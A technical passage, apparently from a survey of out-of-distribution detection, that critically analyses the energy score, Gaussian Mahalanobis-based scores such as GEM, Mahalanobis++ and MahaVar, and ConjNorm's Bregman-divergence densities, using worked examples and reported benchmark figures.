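The score rises from 2 to 18 between x = 2 and x = 10, while the density falls by a factor of about 8 × 10¹³. At the usual 95% threshold, the detector rejects only values within about 0.43 of zero and accepts everything further out, including x = 1,000,000. The top softmax probability also increases with distance from zero, so in this example the energy score ranks inputs in the same order and is no improvement over softmax.

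The missing term is a shared shift, with c(x) = ½x². Subtracting it from both logits recovers the true log-density up to a constant, which is how Morteza and Li derive their score, GEM. A linear classifier cannot include this term because its logits are linear in x. Given enough data, it would learn logits very close to ±2x − 2. The last layer of a deep network is linear in the features, so its logits can lack a similar term.

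### Does training raise or lower the estimated density?

For an image with label y, the classification loss is −f_y(x) + S(x). Liu and colleagues argue that minimising it lowers the energy of the training images, which raises S. Zhang and colleagues argue from the same formula that minimising the loss makes f_y large and S small, and therefore that training drives the estimated density of ID data down and away from the Gibbs form.

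We can check this by taking a small gradient step on the logits themselves. The step changes S in proportion to

p_y − Σᵢ pᵢ²,

where pᵢ is the softmax probability of class i. With two classes at 0.9 and 0.1, S rises if the first label is right (0.9 − 0.82 = 0.08) and falls if the second one is (0.1 − 0.82 = −0.72). The sum of squares never exceeds the largest probability, so S never falls for an image that the network already classifies correctly. That covers most training images, so Liu and colleagues seem to be right about the direction. Zhang and colleagues' argument overlooks that S contains f_y and usually rises with it.

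This calculation doesn't justify the density interpretation, because it treats each image's logits as if they could change independently. A real network shares its weights across all inputs, so a step that raises S on a training image can also raise it on an image of a house number. The loss has no term that keeps S low where there are no training data.

### Equal normalising constants

Peng and colleagues object to the density interpretation for a different reason. They assume equally common classes and write the density of class k as exp(f_k)/Φ(k), where Φ(k) is the normalising constant for that class. The energy score then ranks inputs by their total density only if Φ(k) is the same for every class. For example, if Φ(k) is 1 for cats and 3 for trucks, a cat and a truck get the same score when each has a logit of 5 for its own class and negligible logits for the others, but the truck's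 density is a third of the cat's.

*TriScore* (2026) observes that some classes get systematically larger logits even when the evidence for them is no stronger, so it subtracts each class's average logit on ID data before computing the energy. This amounts to dividing exp(f_k) by a rough stand-in for Φ(k).

Equal constants alone do not make the energy score follow the density of inputs. If we restrict the number-line example to values between −20 and 20, the two constants are equal by symmetry, but the score still rises all the way to the ends of the interval. Peng and colleagues' condition is sufficient only if each class has a density of the form exp(f_k)/Φ(k), and that assumption is in doubt.

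Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022) propose a test of that assumption in *Density-driven Regularization for Out-of-distribution Detection*. If exp(f_y(x))/Z is the joint density, its integral over all inputs must equal the frequency of class y. They add a penalty during training when the two differ. The restricted number-line example also passes this test, since each class gets half the total. The penalty also replaces the integral with an average over training images, which gives too much weight to classes whose images lie close together.

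### Why the score can work anyway

The shift c(x) could be anything in principle, but ordinary training probably keeps it small. The gradients of the loss with respect to the last layer's class weights add up to zero, so plain gradient descent never changes the sum of those weights. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, then shrinks that sum towards zero. Apart from small leftovers, the logits of every input should add up to about zero. In that case

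S(x) = −(1/K) · Σᵢ log pᵢ(x),

so the energy score depends on nothing but the class probabilities.

Unlike softmax confidence, which is only the largest probability, the formula uses all the probabilities, including the tiny ones. If ten logits add up to zero and nine of them are equal, energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11 correspond to top probabilities of 0.99996 and 0.997, close to the 1.0 and 0.99 in Liu and colleagues' example. The difference in energy score between the photograph and the house number could therefore come entirely from class probabilities, with no information about density.

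When the logits sum to zero, the score is high if they are far apart, and for small logits it is about log K plus half their variance. So the score can separate ID from OOD images if the logits are further apart on ID images, as they often are. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* reported in 2017 that networks tend to produce outputs with larger variance across classes on ID images.

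Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that scores based on logits succeed because they detect the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. For example, a network trained on animals and vehicles learns to respond to fur and wheels. An image of a house number has neither, so it produces weak features and small logits. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) similarly explains that training makes feature vectors long, and that unseen images tend to have shorter ones. It adds that unrecognisable or adversarial images can still activate a network strongly.

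On the number line, this would mean that unfamiliar inputs land near zero, between the two classes, where the energy score is lowest. An input at 10 would still pass. The score's success therefore depends on where a network maps unfamiliar images, and the textures that score above much of CIFAR-10 suggest that it doesn't always map them near zero.

Two experiments suggest that the energy score's success at detecting out-of-distribution inputs has little to do with density. Grathwohl and colleagues trained JEM so that the sum of its exponentiated logits would approximate the density of the training data, up to a constant. The model's likelihood separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 67%, while its top softmax probability reached 89%. Liu and colleagues got 91% by applying the same formula as JEM's likelihood to a network trained only to classify. Fitting the density didn't help here,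 although the comparison isn't clean, because the networks differ and JEM's training only approximates maximum likelihood.

*Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) fitted a flow to a CIFAR-10 classifier's feature vectors and found no correlation between a vector's length and its likelihood. If the energy score mostly reflects length, it does not measure how common a feature vector is.

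The best way to combine the logits also varies between networks. The energy score adds the smaller logits' contribution to the largest logit, while softmax confidence falls as the smaller logits grow. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) found that energy, softmax and the largest logit alone ranked differently on a ResNet-50d, a MobileNetV3 and a Swin Transformer. A score that tracked the density in all three networks should keep its advantage across them.

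### Extreme scores on graphs

Unbounded scores cause particular trouble in graphs, where some detectors average each node's energy score with those of its neighbours, so one extreme value distorts the scores of the nodes around it. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs*, attribute the problem to shifts shared by all of a node's logits and to the lack of any limit on the score. Their method, NODESAFE, adds two training penalties, which make the sum of the logits and the length of the logit vector similar across nodes.

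Fixing the length of the logit vector limits the score, but less tightly than the paper states. For ten logits and a length of 10, the paper's formula gives a maximum of 5.5, but one logit of 10 and nine of 0 give a score of 10.0.

On Cora, a network of research papers linked by citations, average FPR95 over three kinds of OOD data was 47.6% with neither penalty and 26.0% with both. The length penalty alone lowered it to 32.1%, while the sum penalty alone raised it to 77.6%. In this case at least, shared shifts seem to harm detection less than differences in length do.

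### Directions the score cannot see

*FEVER-OOD* (Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues, 2024) examines the feature information that a classifier's last layer discards. This layer multiplies the feature vector h by a weight matrix to get the logits, f = Wᵀh. If there are more features than classes, some directions δ satisfy Wᵀδ = 0. Moving h along such a direction changes no logit, so the energy score stays the same. These directions make up the null space of Wᵀ, which has at least 246 dimensions when there are 256 features and 10 classes.

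The energy score stays constant however far the features move along a null direction. A density can give the same value to inputs with different features, but it cannot stay constant in this way, because its integral would be infinite. An OOD input can therefore lie arbitrarily far from all ID data and still have the score of a typical ID image. The same holds for softmax confidence and every other score computed from the logits alone. This may partly explain why the energy score accepted most ordinary photographs on the colon-tissue network, while the Mahalanobis score on that network's features rejected most of them.

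Some other directions change the logits only slightly. Moving the features a distance d orthogonally to the null space of W changes the logit vector by at least d times the smallest non-zero singular value of W. If that value is tiny, a large move in the corresponding direction may barely affect the score.

FEVER-OOD tries to address both problems. It adds a linear layer that compresses the features before the classifier, so that the last layer has a smaller null space, and it penalizes small singular values during training. The extra layer does not shrink the null space of the full map from the original features to the logits, so any benefit from the layer must come from how the rest of the network adapts during training.

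The gains are moderate. With 100 ImageNet classes as the ID data, the changes reduced average FPR95 from 39.98% to 35.93% (the paper's "10.13% decrease" is relative) and raised AUROC from 91.64% to 93.12%. The baseline, Dream-OOD, already trains on artificial outliers, so the result is weak evidence about the energy score of an ordinary classifier.

In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that small weights in the last layer suppress features that don't help to separate the known classes, and that some of those features would help to recognise unknown ones. Their score combines the features before and after the weights act on them, and removing either set made detection worse.

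## Gaussian densities over a network's features

The energy score does not change when an input's features move in a direction that doesn't affect the last layer's output, whereas a density fitted to the features decreases in every direction away from the training data. The usual model gives each class a Gaussian, which needs only a mean and a covariance matrix.

### The recipe

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the method for trained classifiers. It takes one pass over the training images:

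1. Record the feature vector h(x) of every training image.
2. Average the vectors of each class to get the class mean μ_c.
3. Subtract from each vector the mean of its class, and compute a single covariance matrix Σ from all the differences.
4. For a new input, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to each class mean, d_c² = (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c).
5. Combine these distances into one score.

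The inverse covariance matrix scales distances by the data's spread. If two features are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, a difference of 2 units in the first feature adds 1 to the squared distance, while the same difference in the second adds 16.

All classes share Σ partly because there are too few images to estimate a separate matrix for each class. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class. If a network has 512 features, a covariance matrix computed from 500 vectors has no inverse, so the distance would be undefined.

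Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussians by noting that if each class has Gaussian features with the same covariance, Bayes' rule gives class probabilities of exactly the form that a linear layer and a softmax produce. They infer that a trained network's features "might also follow" such Gaussians. This isn't certain, because many other feature densities give the same class probabilities, for the same reason that adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged.

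They also checked that assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean is about as accurate as the softmax on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. This supports the class means and the overall geometry, but provides little evidence about how the density falls off far from the means, where a detector puts its threshold.

### The nearest class or all of them

Lee and colleagues keep only the distance to the nearest class:

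S(x) = −min_c d_c².

GEM, the score of Morteza and Li, uses all k distances:

S(x) = log Σ_c exp(−½ d_c²).

GEM equals the log-density of the assumed mixture up to a constant. With m features, each class has density exp(−½ d_c²)/β, where β = √((2π)^m |Σ|) is the same for every class because they share Σ. If the classes are equally common, the density of the features is

p(h) = (1/k) Σ_c exp(−½ d_c²)/β.

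Taking logarithms gives log p(h) = S(x) − log(kβ), so GEM ranks inputs in the same order as this density. If class c makes up a share w_c of the data, the same steps show that the weighted score log Σ_c w_c exp(−½ d_c²) equals log p(h) + log β.

The nearest-class score can rank inputs in the wrong order. In Morteza and Li's toy data, with classes centred at −2 and 2, the squared distance to the nearest class is 4 at x = 0 and 3.61 at x = 3.9, so the score ranks 3.9 higher. But the density is higher at 0 (0.054) than at 3.9 (0.033), because both classes contribute to the density at 0 and the score includes only one of them.

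In practice the correction is tiny. If M is the largest of the values −½ d_c², then

M ≤ log Σ_c exp(−½ d_c²) ≤ M + log k.

The largest of the k terms in the sum is exp(M), so GEM exceeds M by at most 2.3 for ten classes and 4.6 for a hundred. It reaches that maximum only when the input is equally far from every class. With two classes, if the squared distance to the farther one is 20 larger, that class adds only 0.00005 to GEM. For Gaussian data with 256 features, M varies between ID inputs with a standard deviation of about 11, so the extra terms rarely change how inputs are ranked. Zhang and colleagues add that the mixture's log-density, suitably rescaled, approaches the nearest-class score as the class Gaussians shrink towards points.

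Morteza and Li's results, averaged over the same six OOD datasets that Liu and colleagues used for the energy score, fit this.

| Score | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-100, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 33.01% | 91.88% | 73.60% | 79.56% |
| Nearest-class Mahalanobis | 36.96% | 93.24% | 57.01% | 82.70% |
| GEM | 37.21% | 93.23% | 57.03% | 82.67% |

GEM is very slightly worse than the nearest-class score in all four columns. Morteza and Li emphasise that GEM beats the energy score by 16.57 points on CIFAR-100, but the nearest-class score beats the energy score by 16.59. The gain comes from measuring distances in feature space, not from GEM's exact formula.

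The CIFAR-10 averages don't show how much the results vary between datasets. GEM has an FPR95 of 15.06% on textures and 13.42% on SVHN, compared with 52.79% and 35.59% for the energy score. GEM does worse than the energy score on the four sets of scene images, with 68.03% compared with 40.14% on Places365 and 39.46% compared with 8.26% on cropped LSUN. GEM would have had a clearly better average on a test with more textures and fewer scenes.

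Lee and colleagues got their best results by adding two steps to the plain score. The first changes each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score, which tends to separate ID from OOD images further. The second computes the score at several layers and takes a weighted sum, with weights chosen on validation data. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the plain score had an FPR95 of 45.5%, much worse than ODIN's 13.5%. The pixel changes alone reduced it to 7.7%, and both steps together reduced it to 3.6%. The combined score is no longer the log-density of a single fitted mixture, so its success is weak evidence for the Gaussian model.

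### Distance, dimension and number of classes

Morteza and Li also tested GEM on artificial features drawn from a Gaussian mixture, so that its assumption about the ID data holds exactly. Each class has an identity covariance matrix and a mean at distance r from the origin, and the class means are orthogonal to each other. The OOD points follow a Gaussian with the same covariance, centred at the origin. Each simulation draws 20,000 ID points, in 512 dimensions except where the dimension is varied.

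FPR95 fell as the distance r grew. It was higher with 100 classes than with 10, until r was so large that the difference vanished. With r fixed at 10, FPR95 rose as the dimension increased from 100 to 1,000, and also as the number of classes increased from 10 to 100.

These settings are simple enough to estimate the error by hand, using a normal approximation:

| Dimensions | Classes | Estimated FPR95 at r = 10 |
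|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | under 1% |
| 512 | 10 | about 33% |
| 1,000 | 10 | about 55% |
| 512 | 100 | about 56% |

The squared distance from an ID point to its own class mean averages d, the number of dimensions, with a standard deviation of √(2d). Moving the centre from a class mean to the origin adds r² = 100 to the average, whatever d is. An extra 100 stands out in 100 dimensions, where the standard deviation is 14, but it is much harder to see in 1,000 dimensions, where the standard deviation is 45. More classes raise the error because an OOD point is more likely to lie near one of the means by chance.

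Morteza and Li's Theorem 1 concerns the averages of Σ_c exp(−½ d_c²), which is GEM without the logarithm, over ID and OOD data. Let α_c be half the Mahalanobis distance between the mean of class c and the OOD mean. An OOD point either lies further than α_c from the OOD mean, or lies at least α_c from the mean of class c, in which case that class's term is at most exp(−½ α_c²). Combining the two cases bounds the OOD average, and the bound shrinks to zero as the OOD data move away from the class means. A second bound limits the gap between the ID and OOD averages to the sum of the α_c, so the gap closes if the OOD mean approaches all the class means.

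The first bound is uninformative for these simulations in high dimensions. With r = 10, α_c is 5, but in 512 dimensions nearly all OOD points lie about 22.6 from their own mean. The upper bound on the average is then about k, which holds for any data because no term exceeds 1. The theorem also concerns a difference in averages, while FPR95 depends on how much the scores overlap.

Morteza and Li attribute the effect of dimension to OOD points lying farther from the origin as the dimension grows. This explanation is incomplete, because ID points spread out from their class means in the same way. The extra dimensions hurt detection because they add noise but no information. A detector designed with knowledge of where the OOD data lie could ignore the extra dimensions and check whether the input lies about 10 units along one of the class directions. This would separate ID from OOD data almost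 perfectly, even in 1,000 dimensions.

Real networks may also have features that mostly add noise. In *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Ghosal, Sun and Li (2023) trained a network to compute each class's logit from only the most relevant features. This lowered the Mahalanobis score's FPR95 from 44.55% to 34.68% on CIFAR-10, but only from 56.93% to 55.05% on CIFAR-100. Since the features themselves changed in training, the drop can't be attributed to dimension alone.

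### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Another way to remove the noise is to subtract what all the classes have in common. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, fit one more Gaussian to all the training features, ignoring the labels. If d_0² is the squared distance under this background Gaussian, their score is

S(x) = −min_c (d_c² − d_0²).

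Up to constants, this is twice the log of a likelihood ratio between the best-fitting class and the background. Ren had helped develop the likelihood-ratio score for generative models two years earlier, and this score applies the same idea to features.

The squared distance is a sum of terms l_i²/λ_i, one for each principal direction of the features, where l_i is the displacement along that direction and λ_i is the variance. For a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested against CIFAR-10, Ren and colleagues found that OOD images were further away than ID images in the 120 directions with the largest variance. In the remaining directions, the two were equally far away on average, but those directions still made up much of the total. In directions where the class means coincide, the class Gaussians and the background Gaussian are nearly the same, so their terms cancel when one distance is subtracted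 from the other. In Morteza and Li's simulation with ten classes, the terms cancel in all but nine directions, and those nine are enough to separate the data almost perfectly.

With networks trained from scratch, AUROC rose from 74.91% to 81.01% for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, and from 88.49% to 89.71% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. On a test with DNA from unfamiliar bacteria, it rose from 53.10% to 68.98%. The simplest baseline, the top softmax probability, had AUROCs of 80.14%, 89.27% and 66.53% on the same tests. Much of the gain therefore only brings the Mahalanobis score up to the level of this baseline.

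The gain disappears in some stronger networks. With a vision transformer pre-trained on a large dataset and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the plain distance got 94.42% and the relative distance 93.09%. Ren and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning removes most of the features that don't distinguish the classes, which leaves little to cancel. Cancelling also means that an input that is strange only in directions common to all the classes no longer stands out.

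### Are the features Gaussian?

Zhang and colleagues cite Ghosal and colleagues for the finding that learned features fail the Henze–Zirkler test of multivariate normality. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) got the same result for every class of MNIST digits, but it tested the ten logits, not the features.

*GHOST* (2025) reports nearly the opposite. It tested one feature of one class at a time and rejected normality in only 0.56% to 8.27% of cases, depending on the network. But the Mahalanobis score assumes that the features are jointly normal, which is a stronger condition than each being normal. For example, if one feature is standard normal and a second copies it with a random sign, each is normal, but their sum is zero half the time, so they are not jointly normal.

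A rejection may not matter much either, because only deviations that change the scores affect detection. *Two-Way Is Better Than One* (2026) warns that Mardia's test, another test of multivariate normality, can reject normality over mild deviations in large, high-dimensional samples even when they do no harm.

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, look for such deviations by comparing ImageNet networks on which the score works well with ones on which it works badly. Their main example of failure is SwinV2-B, a vision transformer with 87.1% accuracy. Its Mahalanobis score has an FPR95 of 58.2% on NINCO, a set of OOD images for ImageNet. The FPR95 is 31.3% for a less accurate transformer trained with augreg, a recipe of augmentation and regularisation.

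In high dimensions, vectors drawn from a Gaussian have nearly the same length, close to √(tr Σ + ‖μ‖²). Müller and Hein drew samples from the Gaussians fitted to SwinV2-B's features, and the lengths of these samples varied little, as expected. The lengths of the real features varied far more, both within and between classes. In the augreg network, the feature lengths roughly matched what is expected under a Gaussian.

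The shared covariance matrix also fits some networks badly. Müller and Hein measured the squared relative difference between a class's own variance and the shared variance, averaged over directions and classes. The average was 0.26 for SwinV2-B and 0.05 for the augreg network. The square roots of these averages show that a class's variance in a given direction is typically off by about 50% and 22%, respectively.

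### Mahalanobis++: removing the length

Unequal feature-vector lengths distort the score. In SwinV2-B, long feature vectors get large Mahalanobis distances and short ones get small distances, whether the image is ID or OOD. Many OOD images have short feature vectors, so the detector classifies them as ID.

A feature vector of all zeros shows how this can happen. SwinV2-B has 1,024 features, so the squared Mahalanobis distance from a training image to its own class mean averages 1,024. The zero vector's squared distance to a class is μ_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_c. If any class mean lies within 32 Mahalanobis units of the origin, the zero vector is closer to that class than the average training image is to its own. The zero vector then lies in the empty region inside the shell where most training images lie, like the centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian. The Mahalanobis score fails here because the feature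 vectors are short, which may be the same property that lets the energy score work on unfamiliar images.

Müller and Hein address this by dividing every feature vector by its length, h(x)/‖h(x)‖, before computing the means, the covariance matrix and the distances. This brought the features of SwinV2-B closer to a Gaussian and cut the variance mismatch from 0.26 to 0.12. FPR95 on NINCO fell from 58.2% to 31.3%, the same as the augreg network's.

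Across 44 ImageNet networks and five OOD datasets, normalising lowered the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%. The relative Mahalanobis distance averaged 41.8% without normalisation and 38.9% with it. Only three networks got worse, and two of them were augreg networks, whose feature lengths were not a problem to begin with. Normalising therefore helps only where feature lengths are a problem, which is good evidence for the explanation.

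Results on plain synthetic images also support this. Single-colour images tend to produce weak activations and therefore short feature vectors. One test used 17 types of artificial image that should be easy to reject. With the ordinary score, SwinV2 accepted at least 10% of the images in each of 10 types, and a CLIP transformer did so for 14 types. After normalisation, neither network accepted that many images of any type.

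Normalised features all lie on a sphere, so they cannot be exactly Gaussian, but a Gaussian still approximates the ID features better after normalisation than before it. Normalisation also discards the features' length, so two inputs whose features differ only in length get the same score.

### Distances to the other classes

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, add a term to the normalised score:

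S(x) = −min_c d_c² + a · Var_c(d_c²),

where Var_c is the variance across classes and a is a small weight. An ID image tends to be close to one class and far from all the others, which makes the variance high. OOD images are more often at a similar distance from every class.

The table gives average FPR95. The CIFAR results use a ResNet-18, and the ImageNet results are averages over three networks.

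| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 39.78% | 78.26% | 70.24% |
| Mahalanobis | 66.50% | 90.68% | 62.86% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 49.64% | 70.33% | 47.42% |
| MahaVar | 45.56% | 68.03% | 44.74% |

On CIFAR-100, the plain Mahalanobis score beat the energy score by more than 16 points in Morteza and Li's experiments, but here it loses by 12. The networks and OOD datasets differ, so neither result shows which score is better in general. On CIFAR-10, the energy score still has a lower FPR95 than all three Gaussian scores.

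MahaVar's variance term moves the score away from the density. In the toy data, the squared distances to the two classes are 4 and 4 at x = 0, and 4 and 36 at x = 4. The nearest-class score is therefore the same at both points. GEM ranks x = 0 as more in-distribution, in line with the density, which is twice as high there, while the variance term favors x = 4. GEM's correction follows from the Gaussian model but made no difference on CIFAR, whereas MahaVar's correction, in the opposite direction, lowered FPR95 on all three benchmarks. Kim and Yoon chose the weight a using validation sets that include OOD images, which a user with only ID data would not have.

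## Other density families and the normalising constant

The Mahalanobis scores assume that each class's features follow a Gaussian, but this assumption fits badly for networks such as SwinV2-B. Peng and colleagues also use one density per class but let its shape vary. Their method, ConjNorm, has one parameter, p, which the user tunes for each dataset and network.

They motivate it with a toy example. The GEM score follows the true density well when the data come from two Gaussians with variance 1, centred at 4 and 8, but not when the data come from a mixture of a Gamma distribution and a Gaussian.

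A Gamma distribution covers only positive numbers and has a long right tail. For example, the one with density z·exp(−z) has a mean and variance of 2. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance is symmetric about 2, so it gives −1 and 5 the same density, whereas the Gamma density is zero at −1 and 0.034 at 5.

### Exponential families and Bregman divergences

ConjNorm looks for a better shape among exponential families. An exponential family is a set of densities of the form

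p(z; η) = p₀(z) · exp(⟨z, η⟩ − ψ(η)).

Here z is the feature vector and ⟨z, η⟩ is an inner product. Each value of the natural parameter η specifies one member of the family, and all members share the base density p₀. The cumulant function ψ makes each member integrate to one, so ψ(η) = log ∫ p₀(z)·exp(⟨z, η⟩) dz. The general definition allows a fixed function of the data in place of z. *Bregman geometry in regular exponential families* (Fall, Barat and Dobigeon, 2026) lists the Gaussian, Poisson, Bernoulli, Gamma and Beta distributions among its examples.

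Finding η directly is hard, because ψ involves an integral over the whole feature space. Peng and colleagues avoid it by rewriting the density in terms of its mean, using a Bregman divergence. For a strictly convex, differentiable function φ, this is

d_φ(z, μ) = φ(z) − φ(μ) − ⟨z − μ, ∇φ(μ)⟩.

The divergence is the height of φ above its tangent plane at μ, measured at the point z. It is zero if z = μ and positive otherwise. Swapping z and μ usually changes its value, so it is not a distance in the strict sense.

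Banerjee, Merugu and colleagues (2005), in *Clustering with Bregman Divergences*, prove that every regular exponential family has its own Bregman divergence. "Regular" means that the allowed values of η form an open set. The function φ is the conjugate of ψ, defined as φ(μ) = sup over η of ⟨μ, η⟩ − ψ(η). If μ is the mean of the distribution with parameter η, the theorem states that

p(z; η) = exp(−d_φ(z, μ)) · b(z), where b(z) = exp(φ(z)) · p₀(z).

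The proof takes two lines. Conjugacy gives η = ∇φ(μ) and ψ(η) = ⟨μ, η⟩ − φ(μ). Substituting both into the exponent gives

⟨z, η⟩ − ψ(η) = φ(μ) + ⟨z − μ, ∇φ(μ)⟩ = φ(z) − d_φ(z, μ).

In practice, μ is easy to estimate because its maximum-likelihood estimate is the average of the data, whichever family is used. A detector therefore needs only the average feature vector of each class.

Familiar distances come out as special cases. With φ(z) = ½‖z‖², the divergence is

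½‖z‖² − ½‖μ‖² − ⟨z − μ, μ⟩ = ½‖z − μ‖²,

which is half the squared Euclidean distance. With φ(z) = ½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z, the same steps give ½(z − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ), half the squared Mahalanobis distance. GEM therefore fits the scheme, since it sums exp(−d_φ) over the classes for this φ.

### The p-norm family

ConjNorm uses ψ(η) = ½‖η‖_p², where ‖η‖_p = (Σ|η_i|^p)^(1/p) and p is greater than 1. The conjugate is φ(z) = ½‖z‖_q², with 1/p + 1/q = 1. So p = 2 gives q = 2, and p = 2.5 gives q = 5/3. The divergence is

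d_φ(z, μ) = ½‖z‖_q² + ½‖μ‖_q² − ⟨z, ∇φ(μ)⟩,

where entry i of the gradient is sign(μ_i)·|μ_i|^(q−1)·‖μ‖_q^(2−q).

If a class has mean (1, 0), the gradient at the mean is (1, 0) for every q. For the input (1, 1) at p = 2, the divergence is ½·2 + ½ − 1 = 0.5. At p = 2.5, ‖z‖_q² is 2^1.2 = 2.297, so the divergence is 1.149 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.649. The table adds a second input and p = 1.5, which gives q = 3.

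| Input | p = 1.5 | p = 2 | p = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 0.294 | 0.5 | 0.649 |

At p = 2, both inputs are equally far from the class. Raising p makes (1, 1) the more distant of the two, so the score penalises activity in a feature that is normally zero for the class more than extra activity in a feature that is normally active. Lowering p below 2 has the opposite effect.

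The p-norm family has no covariance matrix, so at p = 2 every class is a Gaussian with variance 1 in all directions. ConjNorm therefore does not contain GEM, although the Bregman framework contains both. Peng and colleagues find that p = 2 is not the best setting on CIFAR. This is evidence only about Gaussians with variance 1 in all directions, though they take it as evidence of the limits of Gaussian assumptions.

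With a single feature, every p-norm of z equals |z|, so the divergence is ½(z − μ)² whatever p is. ConjNorm therefore can't capture the skew of the one-dimensional Gamma distribution above. Peng and colleagues test only GEM in their toy example, so it doesn't show whether ConjNorm would fit a Gamma component better in more dimensions.

### The factor that ConjNorm drops

ConjNorm uses exp(−d_φ(z, μ)) and leaves out the theorem's factor b(z). Peng and colleagues treat this factor as a constant because it is "agnostic to the choice of z", but in the theorem b does not depend on μ but can depend on z. Other derivations of the theorem keep the corresponding term, including *Conjugate Energy-Based Models* (2021), which calls it a bias term, and *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences* (2025).

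For a Gaussian with a fixed covariance, b is constant because exp(φ(z)) cancels the part of p₀ that varies with z. This is unusual. The exponential distribution with mean μ has density exp(−z/μ)/μ for positive z, and its divergence is z/μ − log(z/μ) − 1, so b(z) = 1/(e·z), which varies strongly with z. The table shows the effect of omitting b(z) when μ = 1.

| z | True density | exp(−d_φ), without b |
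|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 0.246 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.406 |

Without b, the score ranks 3 above 0.1, although the density at 0.1 is 18 times higher. A detector using this score would reject inputs near zero, where the data are densest.

Dropping b does no harm in clustering, the application Banerjee and colleagues intended. Assigning an input to a cluster involves comparing the clusters' densities at the same z, and b(z) multiplies them all equally. A detector compares different inputs, for which b(z) can differ, so dropping it can change their ranking.

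The latest version of Peng and colleagues' paper lists a constant factor among its assumptions. The p-norm family has a more fundamental problem, because the theorem applies to it only at p = 2. Banerjee and colleagues note that the cumulant function of a regular exponential family must be infinitely differentiable, and Fall and colleagues list the same property. But with two or more features, ½‖η‖_p² has no continuous second derivative at η = 0 unless p = 2.

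To see why, note that ‖η‖_p² grows with the square of η's length in every direction. If it were twice differentiable at zero, it would have to be a quadratic form, and quadratic forms obey the parallelogram law:

‖u + v‖² + ‖u − v‖² = 2‖u‖² + 2‖v‖².

For u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), the right-hand side is 4. The left-hand side is 4 at p = 2 but 3.48 at p = 2.5.

So no regular exponential family has ConjNorm's cumulant function for any p other than 2. The function exp(−d_φ(z, μ)) is still positive and has a finite integral, so dividing it by that integral gives a valid density. But the theorem doesn't justify choosing this density over one with another shape. The density peaks at the average feature vector, but its mean may be elsewhere.

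### Why each class needs its own constant

Write g_k(z) = exp(−d_φ(z, μ_k)) for class k. Assuming equally common classes, ConjNorm estimates the density of the features as

p̂(z) = (1/K) · Σ_k g_k(z)/Φ(k), where Φ(k) = ∫ g_k(z) dz.

Each g_k equals 1 at its own class mean, regardless of the volume it spreads over. Dividing by Φ(k) corrects for differences in that volume.

The volumes differ when p isn't 2. With two features and p = 2.5, Φ is about 3.8 for a class with mean (10, 0) and about 6.7 for one with mean (10, 10). The class densities therefore peak at 0.26 and 0.15. If the classes don't overlap, a score without the constants would be the same at both peaks.

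This conflicts with ConjNorm's assumption that b is constant. In the theorem, exp(−d_φ(z, μ))·b(z) already integrates to one for every μ. If b were constant, Φ(k) would equal 1/b for every class, and ConjNorm would not need to estimate it.

### Three ways to handle the constant

Peng and colleagues consider three treatments of Φ(k), compare them on two ImageNet networks and adopt sampling.

One option is to assume that the normalising constant Φ(k) is equal for every class. The score is then Σ_k g_k(z), with no constants to compute. The assumption holds exactly at p = 2, where Φ(k) is (2π)^(m/2) for every class and m is the number of features. For other values of p, Peng and colleagues justify it by supposing that the network is expressive enough to make the constants equal. They borrow the idea from work on unnormalised models, which are functions that need not integrate to one. *Bregman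 divergence as general framework to estimate unnormalized statistical models* (2012) describes ways to train such models, including noise-contrastive estimation, which learns a density through logistic regression. An ordinary classifier is not trained this way, so there is little reason to expect equal constants when p ≠ 2.

**Use a kernel estimate.** Kernel density estimation places a small bump at each data point and adds the bumps up. Here the data points are the values of g_k on the n_k training images of class k:

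Φ_KDE(k) = (1/(h · n_k · g_k(z))) · Σ K((g_k(z) − g_k(z′))/h).

K is the shape of the bump, h is its width, and the sum runs over the training features z′ of the class. The formula contains z, the features of the test input, so its value changes with the input and can't be a normalising constant. The formula also seems to be inverted. If the density is g_k/Φ, then Φ is g_k divided by the density, but the formula divides a density estimate by g_k. That estimate also describes how often each value of g_k occurs, not the density of the feature vectors.

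**Estimate it by sampling.** ConjNorm draws n training images with features z_i and computes

Φ_IS(k) = (1/n) · Σ_i g_k(z_i)/p_o(z_i),

with p_o set to "a uniform distribution over the training ID data". Peng and colleagues describe this as importance sampling and call it unbiased, meaning that its expected value is exactly Φ(k).

### What the sampling estimates

Importance sampling works if the points come from the density p_o that appears in the formula. The expected value is then ∫ (g_k/p_o)·p_o dz = ∫ g_k dz, because p_o cancels.

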